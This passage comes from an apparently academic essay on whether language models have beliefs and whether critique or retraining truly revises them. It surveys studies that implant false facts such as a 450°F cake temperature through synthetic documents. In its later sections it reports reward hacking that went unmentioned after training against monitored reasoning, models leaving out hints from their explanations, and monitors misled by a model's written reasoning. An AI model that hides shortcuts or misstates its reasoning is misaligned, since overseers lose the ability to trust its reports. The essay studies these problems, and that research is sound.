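One of several experiments Agolli proposes would use investigations whose soundness researchers already know, including some that reached true conclusions by bad reasoning and false ones by good reasoning. Researchers would vary whether the warning was right, how reliable its source had been and how forcefully it was worded. They could then measure how much more common a possible signal was after sound reasoning than after defective reasoning, looking only at conclusions that the self-assessment rejected, because those are the cases in which a veto would matter.

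Another experiment would test whether the two processes are separate. Researchers would first change the signal inside the model while keeping the warning the same. If Agolli's account fits the model, the model should change which conclusions it keeps but not how it assesses them. Researchers would then hold the signal fixed and change the evaluator's record. The model should now change its self-assessment but still keep the conclusions for which the signal is strong.

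A third experiment would compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that can use the signal but keeps its own checks. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents abandon well-founded conclusions more often after misleading warnings, and that giving the self-assessment access to the signal will reduce conflict without this effect. The effect of training for agreement should depend on which process it changes.

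Researchers would also have to check that training had changed the model's self-assessment and not just what it reports. A model might learn to report approval of a conclusion but still be able to find the error when prompted differently.

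## Does a revised output mean a changed model?

A model that revises an answer, or its account of its own reasoning, may not have changed in any other way. Suppose a model writes a cake recipe with an oven temperature of 450°F, then corrects it after a critic points out that cakes usually bake at 350°F. The critique may have changed only the text of that conversation, so that the next person who asks for a recipe gets 450°F again. If developers train the model on the corrected recipe, it may write 350°F in new conversations too, which is a change in its *disposition*, or what it tends to do. Or the model may have changed its *belief* about cakes. In that case, it should also use the right temperature when it programs an oven or estimates a bakery's running costs, and it should abandon the figure only for a good reason.

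### Whether there is a belief to revise

A model can change its beliefs only if it has some. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) find it too simple to argue that language models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowing something involves believing it. They point out that people can learn from things that know nothing. For example, tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know about the animals.

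Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and ask what would make such a state a belief. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who wrongly believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. A model's initial training only teaches it to predict text. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text best, its inaccuracy would not be a defect. They conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs.

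Later training can give the same states the function of getting things right, and so may turn them into beliefs. They acquire this function when people rate answers partly for truthfulness and training rewards high ratings. Adding a camera, or training on text that developers chose because it was true, could have the same effect. The model is then subject to *coherence norms*, such as the rule against believing both a claim and its opposite, because the two can't both be true. A critic who catches such a model in a contradiction has therefore found a real fault.

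Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Their argument also depends on a model's history. Producing text that happened to be true would not be enough for a model to have beliefs, so two models with identical weights but different histories could differ in whether they have beliefs, and no test of the finished models could tell them apart.

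They also propose a measure of *credence*, or strength of belief. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible replies when someone asks whether a claim is true:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose the model gives 60% to replies such as "yes", 20% to replies such as "no" and 20% to replies that avoid the question. Leaving out the replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If a critique earlier in the conversation changes "yes" to 30% and "no" to 50%, its credence falls to 37.5%. In a new conversation without the critique, its credence is 75% again. This measure depends on the replies being honest, so it fails for models that have learned to lie.

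### The ability to revise

Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, makes openness to evidence part of what a belief is. Someone who thinks that Missoula is the capital of Montana will normally drop the idea when a Montanan friend says that it is Helena. Helton's claim concerns ability, so people can have beliefs that they stubbornly keep, provided that they could revise them with the mental equipment they already have. The argument has two premises:

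1. Anyone who believes something and has strong enough evidence against it, with nothing to undercut that evidence, has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a mental state is able to do so.

It follows that a mental state a person can't revise is something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence. Revising a belief can mean holding it less strongly, suspending it or dropping it. The person must do the revising, but it doesn't have to be voluntary, just as people recognise a friend's voice without choosing to.

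The same style of argument might seem to show that people have no beliefs at all. If people ought to form beliefs only on good evidence, they must be able to, yet some psychologists think that people automatically believe whatever they consider. Helton replies that a supposed norm with this consequence isn't a real norm, and that a norm of revising beliefs doesn't have this consequence, because experiments show that people can revise a wide range of views.

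Language models can meet at least part of this condition. Qwen3-8B corrected about half of its wrong answers after reading relevant evidence. But Helton writes about people, who usually still hold a revised belief the next day. A model with fixed weights can drop a claim in one conversation and state it again in the next. Developers can retrain it, but that looks more like giving the model new equipment than the model using what it has.

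### Second thoughts on the page

Models often write something like "wait, let me reconsider" and then give a better answer. Boggia's essay on the rhetorical figure of self-correction, *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), argues that such phrases can help even with no mind behind them, because the words make other lines of reasoning more probable. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian noted that a show of second thoughts makes a speaker seem less calculating to a judge. Orators could therefore use the figure without having second thoughts, and Boggia thinks a model can also benefit from it without having any.

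Boggia adds that self-correction is reliable only when something concrete supports it, such as a tool's output or a retrieved fact. That fits the experiments in which models gave worse answers after reviewing their own work without help.

The essay also claims that nothing inside a model represents changing its mind, but its measurements concern writing style and can't establish this. Models sometimes recover silently from inserted mistakes, and the internal activity behind those recoveries is a possible counterexample, though it may fall well short of a mind. Boggia's argument shows only that a better answer after "wait" is poor evidence of a changed belief, which leaves open whether some models have beliefs to change.

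### How critique enters the weights

Criticism has a lasting effect on a model only if developers train the model on the results. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early example. A model drafted an answer, criticised the draft against a set of written principles and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model used the principles to pick the better of two answers, and Anthropic used its choices to help set the rewards for further training.

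Training on a rewritten answer means adjusting the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(next piece of the rewritten answer | the request and the pieces so far)

This formula doesn't include the critique. A model trained this way on cake recipes is given a request and a recipe that says 350°F, but not the critic's reason for the change. Jin and colleagues did train a strong model on filtered critiques, but the finished model answers without a critique.

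Boggia's small experiments with such training had opposite results. They aimed to reduce emphatic self-corrections like "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Each training pair contained a passage in this style and a plain paraphrase, much like a draft and its revision. One model, trained to prefer the plain versions in 570 pairs, learned to rank those pairs well, but its use of these self-corrections in new Italian texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. It had apparently learned which version was better without learning to write that way. In a second attempt, Boggia trained a Qwen model directly on the plain versions, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. These were pilot runs with no test of statistical significance, and they concerned style rather than belief.

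### How deep a trained change goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models come to believe claims implanted in them. Most of the claims were false, including one that cakes usually bake at 450°F. The researchers had a model write documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a claim as true, then criticise and revise them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in a prompt and editing particular associations in the model's weights.

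They first tested whether the models used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents generally answered as though cakes baked at 450°F, while directly edited models mostly didn't. Models with the fact in their prompt also did well, so passing this test doesn't show that a change will last.

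Over four turns, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued that the implanted fact was false. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the documents. Telling trained models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles made little difference. Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer didn't help much either. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F.

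Blatant falsehoods were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model appeared to believe the law therefore depended on the task.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from training or from a prompt. Since prompted models often abandoned those claims under pressure, this test is also too easy to pass.

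A stricter version used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims, and researchers trained probes specifically to tell the two apart. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Their success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the generated documents used more words of surprise than normal web pages, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

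These results make it hard to treat durability as the sign of a real belief. Claude, as a separate critic, argued correctly against the false claims and mostly failed to change them. A model that keeps a false claim after four rounds of sound argument shows the firmness that Slocum and colleagues looked for, but little of the responsiveness that Helton requires. The experiment shows only that the model didn't revise the claim. Since Helton allows for stubborn believers, the model may still be able to revise it on better evidence than Claude's arguments.

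### A few hundred reactions to everyday events

Training can also change more in a model than the content of the training data suggests. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to events such as a late bus. Each version of a model was trained on about 340 reactions, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable, worthless or lovable. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck held that such a belief also shapes how people cope, what they notice and how they explain events. The researchers tested whether training on the immediate reactions alone would also affect a model's coping, attention and explanations.

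In all ten models, training on a given belief also changed replies in areas the training had not covered. On a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, the models favoured the reply that matched the belief 16.7% of the time on average before training. After training, the figure for the untrained areas rose to between 31% and 41%.

The effects also appeared on factual questions. The "incapable" and "capable" versions showed about equal knowledge when they had to answer. When "I don't know" was an option, the incapable versions chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer correctly. They were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. A critic that says only whether an answer is right would therefore get fewer corrections from such a model. Training on self-corrections full of apologies could conceivably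 have a similar effect, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. Even in that sense, the evidence is mixed. The trained belief persisted when the models took on other roles, though the shift shrank to 44–88% of its original size. But the models' judgements about other people moved about as much as their judgements about themselves. When the researchers corrected for how likely each reply was in a neutral setting, the shift in one Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. Much of the change may therefore have been a general tendency to produce certain kinds of sentence. The researchers also didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence, the most important test for revision.

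### When training changes only what the model admits

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault that it still has. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high reward) became 61% less frequent. Anyone relying on those words would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

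However, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. The run with this pressure was small and did not contribute to any released model, and a larger one might turn out differently.

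Training had changed this model's disposition, but the change was in what it wrote about shortcuts. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's stated policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Google instead uses what the monitors find to fix weaknesses in its training tasks.

Other models' explanations also leave out influences on their answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An omission doesn't always make an explanation false, because a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them.

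Written reasons can mislead a critic too. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of actions by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison covered. A model's statement that it has reconsidered is similarly weak evidence, because a critic may find it convincing even if nothing else has changed.

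### What would count as genuine revision

The easiest test is to remove the critique and ask the same question in a new conversation. If the old answer comes back, the criticism changed only the text. If the new answer stays, researchers can test it further with tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as the oven software, much as others asked people related questions after a debate. They should score what the model does and ignore what it writes about its reasons, because counting confessions would have made Google's training run look like a success.

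Researchers should then challenge the model's new answer with both sound and unsound arguments and measure how well it tells them apart. If its belief has changed, the model should keep the answer when the arguments against it are unsound and give it up when they are sound. Slocum and colleagues used only challenges that pointed towards the truth, so their tests could show whether the trained models held firm, but not whether they could judge an argument well.

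Researchers could also extend the comparison to training by training one copy of a model on revisions that followed sound critiques and another on revisions that followed matching unsound ones. If both copies learned the revised claims equally deeply, the training would have instilled those claims regardless of whether the critiques were sound. That result seems likely for plausible claims, given how well training on documents implanted false ones.

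A probe of the model's internal activity should classify the new claim as true and the old one as false, and a probe built to find implanted claims should not flag the new claim. Researchers could then alter the activity that the first probe measures and check whether the model's answers change to match, as Agolli proposes for warnings.

A defender of the own-judgement view could accept all of these results and still compare the model to the woman hypnotised into believing that a bridge was safe. She might plan her route by that belief, defend it in argument and represent it in her brain just like her other beliefs. But she has no basis for it that she could recognise as a reason. By contrast, Moran's traveller, who wants to put off a trip to Isfahan, expects to lose that desire if the reasons for it no longer hold.

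Another test is to discredit the critic's reason after the model has revised its answer. Suppose a model changes 450°F to 350°F because a critic cites a baking manual, and is then told that the manual's temperature tables are full of misprints. If the revision depended on the manual, the model should reconsider the temperature. Researchers can easily try this within a conversation. It is much harder after training on rewritten answers, because the model was never shown the critic's reason, so there is nothing to discredit. A single failure wouldn't be conclusive, since people also forget their reasons and sensibly keep their conclusions.

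Even a model that passed this test might not satisfy Boghossian, who wants a reasoner we can hold responsible for its conclusions. Helton requires only that the believer does the revising, which can be as involuntary as recognising a voice. A model that reads a critique and drops its claim might meet this standard, although the change ends with the conversation. Retraining makes a lasting change, but the developers do it to the model, so the change has a weaker claim to be the model's own.
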